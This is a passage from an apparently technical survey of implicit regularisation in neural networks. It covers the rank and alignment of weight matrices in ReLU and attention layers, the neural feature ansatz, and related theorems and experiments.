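A small example shows how the failure affects the singular values. The positive class contains the input $x_1=(0.87,\,0.5)$, and the negative class contains $x_2=(-0.87,\,0.5)$. Both inputs have length 1, and they are 120° apart. We train a network with two hidden ReLU neurons and one output, using the exponential loss. At initialization, the first neuron is active only on $x_1$ and has a positive output weight, while the second is active only on $x_2$ and has a negative output weight.

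Each neuron gets gradients only from its own example, so $w_1$ grows along $x_1$ and $w_2$ along $x_2$. Late in training both have nearly the same length $r$, and

$$W_1W_1^\top\approx r^2\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2^\top W_2\approx r^2\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries agree, as the neuron-level law requires, but the off-diagonal entries differ by $r^2/2$, which grows without limit. The stable rank of $W_1$ tends to 4/3, whereas the weight matrices of a linear network trained on the same two examples would tend to rank one.

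In a rank-one solution, $w_1$ points right and $w_2$ points left, and each neuron is still active on only one example. But this solution needs a squared norm of 4.62 to give both examples a lead of 1, while the solution above needs only 4. Minimising the norm therefore doesn't minimise the rank here, and training favours small weights.

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, prove that a similar failure occurs with squared loss. Their network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and it must fit two examples whose target vectors are linearly independent. An exact fit with a rank-1 first layer exists whenever the two input vectors point in different directions. But if the input vectors are more than 90° apart and the weights start small enough, then whenever gradient flow converges to an exact fit, the first layer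 has rank 2.

A matrix of rank 2 can still be very close to rank one, so Timor and colleagues also bound how close it gets. They start the second layer at zero and the first at small random weights. If the angle between the inputs is $\theta$, then with probability at least

$$2\left(\frac{\theta}{2\pi}\right)^2$$

the two rows of the first layer end with comparable lengths and a substantial angle between them. This is the probability that each neuron starts active on a different one of the two inputs. It is 0.22 at 120° and approaches 0.5 as the inputs become opposite.

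The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. At 120°, it puts the rows' lengths between 0.87 and 1.42 and the angle between them somewhere from 60° to 150°, which on its own ensures a stable rank of only about 1.05. When the initial weights are tiny, the rows end up almost exactly along the inputs, and the stable rank is close to

$$\frac{2}{1+|\cos\theta|}.$$

That is 4/3 at 120° again, but only 1.07 at 150°.

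Timor and colleagues ran their simulation 288 times with inputs 90.6° apart, an angle at which this formula gives almost 2, and initial weights of length 0.0001. In 79 runs the loss became negligible, and in all of these the weight matrices had rank 2, with a stable rank well above 1. The other runs did not fit the data. This can easily happen with only two neurons, because the weights of a neuron that starts inactive on both inputs never change.

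### Very deep networks with the largest margin

Depth changes the picture. Timor and colleagues consider a ReLU network with one output that solves the margin problem exactly. Suppose that a network of $k$ layers, each with Frobenius norm at most $B$, can give every example a lead of at least 1. They then prove that in the optimal network with $k'>k$ layers, at least as wide as the shallow one, the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm satisfies

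$$\frac1{k'}\sum_{l=1}^{k'}\frac{\|W_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_F}\;\ge\;\frac1{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{\sqrt2}{B}\right)^{k/k'}\sqrt{\frac{k'}{k'+1}},$$

provided that at least one input has length at most 1. The ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix, and its inverse square is the stable rank.

The proof compares two bounds. One can turn the shallow network into a deep one by scaling down its layers and adding layers that pass on the result. This limits the Frobenius norms of the optimal network. An input of length at most 1 must also produce an output of size at least 1, so the spectral norms must average at least 1. In a very deep network, the two bounds are close, so the singular values other than each layer's largest must be small on average.

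This bound tends to $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, which corresponds to a stable rank of 2. The factor $1/\sqrt2$ arises because a binary classifier has to pass on both positive and negative results, and a single ReLU unit can carry only one sign. A companion theorem covers exact fits to non-negative targets, as in squared loss. One unit per added layer is enough in that case, and the bound $(1/B)^{k/k'}$ tends to 1. The table compares the two bounds on the average ratio for a shallow network with $k=3$ and $B=10$.

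| Layers in the deep network | Largest margin, two classes | Smallest exact fit, non-negative targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| no limit | 0.71 | 1 |

The gap between the columns probably doesn't come only from a loose proof. A layer can pass the positive and negative parts of a signal through separate units, without changing their size, with a squared Frobenius norm of 2. A rank-one layer with weights $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$ does the same, but its squared norm is 4. Minimising the norm therefore favours two equal singular values in such a layer.

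Both theorems are about global optima. For a ReLU network, gradient flow on the logistic loss is guaranteed to reach only a KKT point, and nobody has shown that gradient flow on squared loss finds the smallest exact fit. Weight decay pushes training towards small weights in both cases, so the theorems are more relevant to training with weight decay than without it. They also bound only an average over layers, so a few layers could have a much higher rank than the rest.

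### Linear layers at the end of a ReLU network

Linear units are always active, so the full matrix relation holds between consecutive linear layers even if the rest of the network is nonlinear. Le and Jegelka use this to prove a low-rank result that does not require extreme depth. If a ReLU network with one output ends in several fully connected linear layers, the last matrix is a single row, and the argument for linear networks applies layer by layer from that matrix back to the last ReLU. As their norms grow, the linear layers approach rank one and align with each other.

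For logistic loss and linearly separable data, the theorem requires that the initial loss be below that of a network that outputs zero, and that the limiting direction of the weights have no zero entries. The second condition ensures that the weights eventually stop changing sign, but it excludes some ordinary outcomes. In the two-neuron example where one neuron never activates, that neuron's share of the weights tends to zero, so the condition fails.

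The result is weaker when the final linear part contains convolutions or residual blocks. Le and Jegelka study residual blocks whose skip path has its own trained weight matrix. The stable rank of a fully connected layer is at most 8 in the limit if one such block lies between it and the last layer, and at most 64 if two do. Convolutional layers add a factor that depends on their dimensions.

Le and Jegelka offer this weaker bound as an explanation for an observation by Ji and Telgarsky, who trained the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10. In some of its late fully connected layers, the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm levelled off below 1. The bound allows such values but does not predict them, and the theorem does not cover AlexNet, which has ReLU units between its fully connected layers. A simpler explanation, for at least the last layer, is that CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a network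 with a rank-one matrix of logit weights can predict only two.

### Measurements in larger networks

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the weight matrices of four networks during training: an image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator (a UNet), a speech recogniser (an LSTM) and a transformer language model. Yunis measured each matrix's effective rank as the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum, divided by the matrix's ordinary rank. The large singular values grew disproportionately, so the effective rank fell in nearly all the matrices, though by different amounts in different layers. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last left the loss close to that of the full network.

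These trends depend on weight decay as well as the loss. In Yunis's experiments, stronger decay lowered the effective rank of all four networks, until the weights collapsed altogether. In a separate experiment, a transformer trained on modular addition developed low-rank weights only with enough weight decay. This is plausibly because decay shrinks every singular value, while the gradient of the loss offsets this shrinkage mainly for the large ones.

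Alignment between neighbouring layers was much weaker than the linear theory suggests. Yunis compared the output directions of each matrix with the input directions of the next, pairing them in order of singular value. The layers were not aligned at the start, so they did not meet the balance condition that many proofs assume. A weak alignment of the top directions appeared soon after training began and then became more diffuse. Strong weight decay did not produce tight alignment, except in the transformer with the most decay.

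The labels also affected rank and alignment. When Yunis trained a fully connected network on true labels without weight decay, its middle layers had low effective rank and stayed aligned despite the nonlinearities between them. With random labels, the effective rank was much higher, and the alignment appeared and then vanished. VGG and LSTM networks showed the same pattern more weakly. Low rank therefore depends partly on whether the labels have a structure that a few directions can capture.

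Studies of other transformers also find little alignment. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) compares the Jacobians of adjacent blocks, the matrices of derivatives of each block's output with respect to its input, in three language models. The top 64 singular directions of adjacent Jacobians overlapped no more than random directions would. A transformer block adds the result of its computation to its input, so the unchanged input could hide alignment between the computations. With that input excluded, alignment peaked in the middle layers of one model, OLMo, but the overlap in Llama was only 1.2 times the random level. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) compares eigenvectors instead and finds that the dominant ones usually point in quite different directions from one layer to the next in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

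The singular values of language models may reach their final proportions early in training. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) measures the cosine between the current and final singular values in GPT-2 and LLaMA models, and finds that it approaches 1 long before the corresponding cosine for the weights does. Part of this difference comes from the measure. Singular values are nonnegative and listed from largest to smallest, so the cosine between two lists is high even when their shapes differ. A flat list and one that falls in a straight line to zero have a cosine of 0.87, whereas two unrelated weight matrices have a cosine near zero.

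Low-rank weights also need not produce low-rank features. In *TGO-I*, Kapil and Upla (2026) trained a vision transformer on 100 classes of images for 100 epochs and measured the effective rank of its activations. The effective rank rose in nearly every layer, and it rose most in the final feature vector that the classifier uses. The rank of the weights can fall while the rank of the features rises, because a layer can amplify what was weak in its input. If the features vary ten times as much along one axis as along another, a matrix that stretches the weaker axis tenfold has a stable rank of 1.01, yet its output varies equally along both. The rise is also compatible with neural collapse, which would spread the class means equally over 99 directions.

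### Alignment without balanced weights

Weak alignment between neighbouring weight matrices does not rule out the singular-value dynamics of linear networks. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, look for alignment in the Jacobian of the whole network instead. For a ReLU network without biases, it has the form

$$J=W_LD_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where each $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Haas and colleagues keep these gates fixed, which makes the network linear.

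They prove that at random initialization the leading singular values of $J$ separate exponentially as layers are added. The $k$-th one behaves like $e^{\gamma_kL}$, with $\gamma_1>\gamma_2>\dots$, so the ratio of each to the one before it tends to zero. However, for layers of width 128 with all units active, their formula gives a difference of about 0.004 between $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, so a tenfold gap between the two largest singular values takes almost 600 layers.

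Separation then forces alignment. Suppose $A$ is the product of the later layers and $B$ that of the earlier ones, so that $J=AB$. If the singular values of $A$ are far apart, $A$ stretches almost everything towards its own top output direction, whatever $B$ does first. For example, let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top output direction of $AB$ differs from that of $A$ by 31.7° when $\sigma=2$ and by 0.6° when $\sigma=100$. The theorem requires only separated singular values and a mild condition on $B$, so the layers need not be balanced.

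This alignment is between part of the network and the whole, so it is compatible with what Yunis measured. Neighbouring matrices are not aligned when they are random and independent, but a long product of such matrices still aligns with its later half. Haas and colleagues simulated networks at initialization with all units active, and scored how well the directions of the later half matched those of the full product. The score was 0.26 with two layers, 0.49 with ten and 0.84 with twenty. It rises long before the gaps are tenfold, probably because it also counts matches between directions of nearly the same rank. Training a ten-layer gated network on handwritten digits increased the alignment further.

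If the singular values scale exponentially with depth throughout training and the directions stay aligned, each singular value $s_k$ of $J$ approximately follows the growth law for balanced linear networks, with speed proportional to $L\,s_k^{2-2/L}$, up to a factor that varies between singular values. Haas and colleagues assume that both conditions hold during training but don't prove it, and they call these assumptions deliberately strong. In a real ReLU network, the gates also differ between examples and change as the weights change, so there is no single matrix $J$ whose singular values can be tracked.

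### Key and query matrices in attention

Attention layers have their own softmax, which creates a second kind of margin. Given a query vector $z$ and a sequence of token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_T$, an attention layer computes a score $x_t^\top KQ^\top z$ for each token, where $K$ and $Q$ are the trained key and query matrices. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the tokens.

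Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, study one such layer followed by a fixed linear classifier for two classes. In each sequence, one token would give the correct class the largest lead if the layer passed on only that token. Any weight on the other tokens lowers the lead, so the loss is smallest when the best token gets all the weight. Softmax can only approach this, so no finite $KQ^\top$ minimizes the loss. Because the classifier is fixed, the loss need not tend to zero, and the growth of $KQ^\top$ comes from the softmax inside the network rather than from cross-entropy.

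Write $W=KQ^\top$, and let $x_{\rm best}$ be the best token of a sequence. The corresponding margin problem is to find the smallest $W$ for which

$$(x_{\rm best}-x_t)^\top W z\ge1$$

for every other token in every sequence. What counts as smallest depends on how one trains the layer. Training $W$ as a single matrix favours a small Frobenius norm. Training $K$ and $Q$ separately favours a small nuclear norm of their product, for the same reason as in a two-layer linear network.

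Suppose there are two sequences of two tokens each, with perpendicular queries of length 1. In each sequence, the difference between the better and the worse token also has length 1, and these two differences are 60° apart. The matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm has singular values 1.22 and 0.71. The one with the smallest nuclear norm has rank one, with a singular value of 1.63. If the differences were perpendicular, the rank-one matrix would have the same nuclear norm as the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm, so minimizing the nuclear norm would no longer favor rank one. Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore lowers the rank only when different sequences can share a direction.

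Tarzanagh and colleagues prove these preferences for the regularisation path, the curve of lowest-loss weights at each norm. Gradient descent on the single matrix $W$ can instead converge to a local solution, in which attention selects tokens that are better than their closest competitors but not the best in their sequence. In experiments on random data, gradient descent reached the global solution more often as the token dimension grew, and almost always when it was large. When $K$ and $Q$ were trained as separate matrices, their product also aligned with the nuclear-norm solution.

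Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a proof for gradient flow on separate matrices $K$ and $Q$ in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*. They use the exponential loss and assume that all tokens other than the best have equal value to the classifier, that the initial loss is small enough, and that the direction of $KQ^\top$ converges. If $K$ and $Q$ are diagonal, the limit has the smallest nuclear norm among diagonal solutions.

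The result for full matrices also requires the initial singular vectors to match the data, the best tokens of different sequences to be perpendicular, the queries to be perpendicular to each other, and each query to be parallel to its own best token. On such data, each margin constraint involves only one singular value, so the same matrix minimises both the nuclear and the Frobenius norm. Therefore, only the theorem for diagonal matrices can distinguish a preference for low nuclear norm from a preference for low Frobenius norm.

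*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves, under some technical assumptions, that a combined key-query matrix in a minimal attention model trained with squared loss can grow logarithmically and align with a maximum-margin solution. This supports the view that the softmax inside the attention layer is enough to create the bias. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) finds that training the scores together with the value vectors that attention averages also concentrates attention on few tokens, even when more evenly spread attention weights could give the same predictions.

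The key and query matrices are also the part of a transformer to which the linear theory applies most directly. When the attention scores depend on $K$ and $Q$ only through their product, gradient flow keeps the whole matrix $K^\top K-Q^\top Q$ constant, however nonlinear the rest of the network is. If both matrices grow large, their singular values and right singular vectors must therefore come to match. Consistent with this, the query and key matrices in Yunis's language model were more aligned than other neighbouring pairs, whose alignment was weak.

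## How do weight directions come to match feature directions inside a network?

Gradient descent builds a layer's weights from that layer's inputs. An input contributes more if changing the layer's output on that example would lower the loss. The learned weight directions therefore tend to match the feature directions that affect the loss, which may not be the directions in which the features vary most. The match is exact in some linear networks, and weight decay makes a related formula exact in any network that has fully converged. In nonlinear networks, the best-known version is an approximation that can fail badly.

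### What an update adds to a layer

Consider a layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. For example $i$, let the backward signal $\delta_i$ be minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $Wh_i$. One step of gradient descent adds

$$\Delta W=\eta\sum_i\delta_ih_i^\top .$$

In the last layer of a classifier with cross-entropy loss, $\delta_i$ is the one-hot label minus the predicted probabilities, and the sum is $(Y-P)H^\top$. In earlier layers, $\delta_i$ is computed by backpropagation, and the sum has the same form. After any number of steps, the learned part of $W$ is a sum of outer products of backward signals and inputs.

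The directions of largest variance come from a different sum, $\sum_ih_ih_i^\top$, which pairs each input with itself. A strong feature can dominate this sum and still cancel out of every update, as the horizontal direction did in the earlier example with inputs $(\pm10,\pm1)$.

### The neural feature ansatz

To predict the weight directions, we need a measure of which input directions matter to the network. For a network with one output $f$, the average gradient outer product is

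$$A=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla_hf(x_i)\,\nabla_hf(x_i)^\top .$$

If $z$ is a unit vector, then $z^\top Az$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes as the layer's input moves along $z$. When the network has several outputs, $A$ is the sum of their individual matrices.

The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that after training

$$W^\top W\propto A^{\alpha}\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0.$$

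An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer. The Gram matrix on the left equals $\sum_i\sigma_i^2v_iv_i^\top$, so its eigenvectors are the input directions of $W$ and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. The ansatz therefore describes both the directions and their relative strengths. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed it in a 2022 preprint, and researchers have observed the relation in experiments on fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and on transformers.

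Researchers usually test it with the cosine similarity between the two matrices,

$$\rho(F,G)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(F^\top G)}{\|F\|_F\,\|G\|_F}.$$

This score can be high even for unrelated matrices if both are close to a multiple of the identity. It is also never negative, because neither matrix has negative eigenvalues. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) measured the score in a network with five linear layers, using $\alpha=1/5$. It was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 after. Taking a fifth root probably explains much of the high starting score, because it makes eigenvalues more equal. For example, eigenvalues of 100 and 1 become 2.5 and 1.

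### How much of the match comes from training

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to the layer's output on example $i$. By the chain rule $\nabla_hf=W^\top g_i$, so

$$A=W^\top BW,\qquad B=\frac1n\sum_ig_ig_i^\top .$$

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) use this decomposition in *Feature learning as alignment* to separate the correlation that training contributes from the correlation that is automatic because $W$ appears on both sides of the ansatz. For example, if $B$ is a multiple of the identity, the ansatz holds with $\alpha=1$ for any weights, trained or not.

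Otherwise the match depends on the output side of the layer. If the eigenvectors of $B$ are the output directions $u_i$ of $W$, with eigenvalues $b_i$, then

$$A=\sum_ib_i\sigma_i^2\,v_iv_i^\top ,$$

which has the same eigenvectors as $W^\top W$. If $B$ points elsewhere, $A$ mixes the input directions with each other.

Beaglehole and colleagues tested this on a regression task with Gaussian inputs, where the target was

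$$x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_4+x_4x_5+x_5x_1$$

and all other coordinates were irrelevant. After training, the first layer's correlation (with $\alpha=1$) was 0.93. $B$ was far from the identity, since the standard deviation of its eigenvalues was 5.9 times their average. The researchers then replaced $B$ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, and the correlation fell to 0.53. Training had therefore aligned $B$ with the weights. But a score of 0.53 requires no such alignment, so it is a better baseline for this task than zero.

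### Why the learned part aligns

The random initial weights $W_0$ obscure the match, so Beaglehole and colleagues look only at the learned part, $\bar W=W-W_0$, and define the centred correlation as $\rho(\bar W^\top\bar W,\ \bar W^\top B\bar W)$.

Let $r_i$ be minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output $f$ on example $i$, which measures the error, so that $\delta_i=r_ig_i$. After a short time $t$ of gradient flow, $\bar W\approx t\sum_ir_ig_ih_i^\top$, and therefore

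$$\bar W^\top\bar W\approx t^2\sum_{i,j}r_ir_j\,\Gamma_{ij}\,h_ih_j^\top,\qquad \bar W^\top B\bar W\approx\frac{t^2}{n}\sum_{i,j}r_ir_j\,(\Gamma^2)_{ij}\,h_ih_j^\top,$$

where $\Gamma_{ij}=g_i^\top g_j$. Apart from a constant factor, the two matrices differ only in that one contains $\Gamma$ and the other $\Gamma^2$. If all the $g_i$ are equal, for instance, $\Gamma^2$ is a multiple of $\Gamma$ and the centred correlation is 1 as soon as training starts. This calculation holds for any loss and needs no weight decay.

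Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation tends to 1 at the first instant of training for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The theorem assumes squared loss, no weight decay, outputs that start at zero, and a target with a linear component. With labels of 1 and −1, the result also holds for the logistic loss, because only the initial errors matter, and at zero output each error is half the label instead of the whole label.

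In experiments with fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, the centred correlation was consistently higher than the ordinary one. In most settings, the ordinary correlation later rose to the same level as the learned part outgrew the initial weights. With large initial weights, the ansatz did not develop on the regression task above. Beaglehole and colleagues then fixed the length of each layer's steps, making them long in the first layer and very short in the others. Both correlations came close to 1 at every initial scale, and the first layer picked out the relevant coordinates more clearly. This is good evidence that the learned part produces the match.

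The data can also prevent the match from forming early. Beaglehole and colleagues built a dataset in which one group of examples had labels of almost zero. Under squared loss with outputs near zero, these examples have almost no error, so they contribute almost nothing to the first update. Their gradients still count fully in $B$. By choosing the inputs for this group, they could make the two matrices nearly unrelated at the start of training.

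This construction would not work with the logistic loss, because every example then has an error of one half at zero output. Late in training, however, cross-entropy creates a similar gap, because examples that the network classifies confidently add almost nothing to the updates, but $A$ still counts every example equally.

### A formula that follows from weight decay

Weight decay makes it possible to derive a relation instead of guessing one. It adds $\tfrac\lambda2\|W\|_F^2$ to the average loss, so at a critical point, where the gradient is zero,

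$$\lambda W=\frac1n\sum_i\delta_ih_i^\top .$$

Multiplying on the left by $W^\top$, and using $W^\top\delta_i=-\nabla_h\ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, gives

$$W^\top W=-\frac1{n\lambda}\sum_i(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^\top .$$

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, propose this formula as an alternative to the ansatz. It applies to cross-entropy, squared loss or any other differentiable loss, and to any layer that acts by matrix multiplication, with no exponent to choose. Unlike $A$, it pairs each input with its effect on the loss, as the updates do. The formula only rewrites the condition that the gradient is zero, so it always holds at a critical point, and experiments can only test how close training gets to one.

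Boix-Adsera and colleagues leave the case without weight decay open. For homogeneous networks trained with cross-entropy, the KKT equation of the margin problem supplies a version in the limit. With two classes and labels $y_i=\pm1$, its part for one layer is

$$W=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,g_ih_i^\top,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W^\top W=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,(\nabla_hf_i)\,h_i^\top .$$

The multipliers $\lambda_i$ now replace the errors, and only examples with the smallest margin contribute. This version has the same limitations as Lyu and Li's theorem, including very slow convergence to a KKT point.

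In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers, using squared loss and weight decay. At convergence, their formula generally matched the weights better than the ansatz did. But the formula's correlation with the weights was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so it describes the features of a trained network better than it explains how they form.

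The two formulas often work equally well in practice. A kernel method, which predicts from similarities between examples, can use the matrix from either formula to repeatedly rescale its inputs. Across 120 tabular datasets, average accuracy was 85.2% with the new formula, 85.1% with the ansatz and 83.7% without rescaling. Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain the agreement by writing both matrices as sums over pairs of training examples. For kernels based on inner products, the sums differ only in the similarity measure applied to each pair, and the two measures were nearly proportional on a modular addition task.

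The formulas can also disagree almost completely. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a two-layer network with squared activations on the target

$$0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4 .$$

Almost every input was $(1,1,0,0)$, and one in 100,000 came from a broader distribution. At the common input, the target changes only with $x_1$ and $x_2$. Therefore, if the network computes the target exactly, the diagonal entries of $A$ are about 24 times as large for these two coordinates as for the other two. But the term $x_3x_4$ has a coefficient 50 times as large, so it needs larger weights. With the smallest weights that compute the target, the diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are about 7% of those for $x_3$ and $x_4$.

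After a million steps with squared loss and weight decay, the cosine similarity with $W^\top W$ was 0.994 for the new formula and below 0.068 for the ansatz. The dataset is artificial, but it isolates a real weakness of the ansatz, which is that $A$ scales directions by how often they matter, while the network's weights must also be large enough to handle rare cases.

### Gradient noise and weight decay

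Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose a broader conjecture, the Canonical Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, training makes three matrices on the input side of a layer proportional to one another: the average of $hh^\top$ for the features, the average outer product of the loss gradients, and $W^\top W$. The hypothesis also includes the same relations among the corresponding three matrices on the output side, one of which is $WW^\top$. The three pairs on each side give six relations in total.

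If all six hold, the non-zero singular values of $W$ must be equal. The output features are $Wh$, so if the average of $hh^\top$ is proportional to $W^\top W$, the average of $(Wh)(Wh)^\top$ is proportional to $(WW^\top)^2$. The hypothesis also makes this average proportional to $WW^\top$, so $WW^\top$ must be proportional to its own square. This is possible only if its non-zero eigenvalues, which are the squares of the non-zero singular values of $W$, are all equal. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for the last layer of a balanced classifier, where Ziyin and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that it is equivalent to a form of neural collapse.

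In their explanation, weight decay shrinks a layer's outputs at every step of stochastic gradient descent, while the noise from using only a few examples at a time spreads them out. If the features have stopped changing on average, these two effects and the remaining learning must cancel. The argument works for any loss, but it requires weight decay and assumes that the features and backward signals have nearly the same length on every example.

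Ziyin and colleagues derive all six relations by assuming that both $W$ and its Gram matrices have stopped changing on average. If the average update is zero, the average change in $WW^\top$ is the average of $\Delta W\,\Delta W^\top$, which is zero only if every update is zero. With updates from one example at a time, $\delta_ih_i^\top$ would then have to be the same multiple of $W$ for every example, so $W$ would have rank one. Ziyin and colleagues recognise that the two conditions conflict and give this as a main reason why the relations break. The theorem is therefore better read as describing which forces push towards alignment than as proving that large networks reach it.

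Their measurements fit that interpretation. In a ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, all six relations held well in the last two fully connected layers. In fully connected networks trained on regression, all six held strongly in the hidden layers when weight decay was large. When weight decay was small, only one relation on each side remained strong. The one on the input side was between $W^\top W$ and the loss gradients, and it closely resembles the ansatz.

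Where the relations do not hold, Ziyin and colleagues predict that powers of the matrices become proportional instead. In a six-layer transformer language model, the eigenvalues of the feature matrix scaled as the third power of those of the gradient matrix in the first layer, as the second power in the second layer, and in direct proportion in later layers. These exponents fit the theory, but the theory allows a wide range, from 1/3 to 3.

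Replacing the output gradients in $A$ with loss gradients also removes an ambiguity. If we multiply the outputs by an invertible matrix and undo this inside the loss, the predictions stay the same but $A$ changes. With cross-entropy, adding the same function of the input to every logit also changes $A$ without changing any probability. Loss gradients are unaffected in both cases. But they also weight each example by its squared error, so with two classes, an example whose correct logit leads by 2 counts about 44 times as much as one whose correct logit leads by 4.

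### When the ansatz is exact, and when it fails

In a deep linear network with balanced weights, the ansatz for the first layer holds exactly at every moment of gradient flow. With two layers, balance means $W_2^\top W_2=W_1W_1^\top$, so

$$A=W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2W_1=W_1^\top(W_1W_1^\top)W_1=(W_1^\top W_1)^2 .$$

Tansley and colleagues repeat this step for $L$ layers and get $W_1^\top W_1=A^{1/L}$. The exponent depends on depth, so no single value can work for all networks. The result holds for any differentiable loss and needs no weight decay.

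If the weights start unbalanced, weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the imbalance like $e^{-2\lambda t}$, and Tansley and colleagues prove that the gap in the ansatz is at most of order $e^{-2\lambda t/L}$. This can still take a long time. In one of their regression experiments, with a weight decay of 0.01 and a step size of 0.0001, the imbalance would fall to 2% of its starting value at the theoretical rate after 60,000 passes through the data, or about 1.9 million steps. Deeper networks also aligned more slowly in their experiments.

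On separable data, cross-entropy can align $W_1^\top W_1$ with $A^{1/L}$ without weight decay. As the weights grow, the constant imbalance becomes negligible, and the cosine similarity between the two matrices tends to 1. Convergence is far slower than with weight decay because the relative imbalance shrinks only like $(\log t)^{-2/L}$.

With ReLU units, the ansatz can fail even when the network computes the target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues consider the function $\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0)$, with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden neurons must use one neuron for each term, so up to rescaling of the neurons

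$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries of $A$ come from the quadrant where both neurons are active. No positive power of $A$ is diagonal, so the ansatz fails for every exponent and every loss. But the cosine similarity between these matrices is still 0.89, so an experimenter could easily count this case as support for the ansatz.

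Adding a third neuron with incoming weights $(1,1)$ and an outgoing weight of zero doesn't change the network's output, but it makes the ansatz exact with $\alpha=1$. Whether the ansatz holds exactly therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training produces. The exponent can also differ from the value of 1/2 for a balanced two-layer linear network. In the earlier example of two ReLU neurons that each respond to one of two inputs, $A$ tends to a multiple of $W^\top W$ as training continues, so the exponent is 1.

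A network can also fit the target well without $A$ reflecting the target's structure. For example, adding the ripple $0.1\cos(100x_1)$ to the target $x_2$ changes its value by at most 0.1, but the ripple's slope reaches 10. A network that learned only $x_2$ would still have a small error, even though the target's gradient matrix now depends mostly on $x_1$.

Weights in nonlinear networks can nonetheless align with the directions that matter for the target. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks with weight decay on a regression target that varied along only 5 of 20 input dimensions. In networks of two to five layers, the singular values of the first layer reflected this low-dimensional structure, and they did so more accurately with more data.

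### Matching directions without matching strengths

The ansatz fails in the quadrant example because the eigenvalues differ, although the two matrices do share a set of eigenvectors. Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore studies a weaker condition based on the commutator

$$[F,G]=FG-GF .$$

For symmetric matrices, the commutator is zero exactly when they share a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. It is zero for the quadrant example.

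For the matrices in the ansatz, Nyström derives the identity

$$[A,W^\top W]=W^\top\,[B,WW^\top]\,W .$$

The term on the right is the mismatch on the output side of the layer. Multiplying by $W$ on both sides scales the mismatch between two output directions by the product of their singular values. If both singular values are 0.1, the mismatch shrinks a hundredfold. A layer can therefore look well aligned from its input side because its weights suppress the misaligned directions.

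Nyström then splits the output-side mismatch of each hidden layer into four terms. One carries the next layer's mismatch backwards. The other three come from the imbalance between the Gram matrices of adjacent layers, differences between examples in the output's sensitivity, and the ReLU gates, which indicate the active units on each example. All four terms vanish in a balanced linear network. The identities hold for any differentiable loss and do not require weight decay.

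The gate term depends on the commutator of the gates and $WW^\top$. This is zero on an example only if the incoming weights of every active unit are perpendicular to those of every inactive unit, which the loss does not require. In Nyström's experiments on regression networks, the expected loss fell about a thousandfold, but the normalised mismatch between the gates and $WW^\top$ did not fall.

The same can happen with an exponential tail. In the case where two ReLU neurons each respond to a different input, the angle between the neurons' weight vectors stays near 120° as the exponential loss tends to zero. The norm of the gate commutator therefore stays at about 0.45 times the norm of $WW^\top$. But the contributions from the two examples have opposite signs and cancel, so the ansatz can hold in the limit despite the mismatch on each example.

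Nyström found another kind of cancellation in the interior layers of deeper networks. The term carried back from the next layer and the imbalance term were both large but strongly opposed, so the total mismatch was much smaller than its parts. This persisted across the depths and widths tested and on two regression benchmarks. The amount of cancellation depends partly on how the mismatch is split into four terms. That split is not unique, and rescaling adjacent layers changes the terms without changing the function. Even so, a small total mismatch is not evidence that each source of misalignment has disappeared.

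### Matching subspaces

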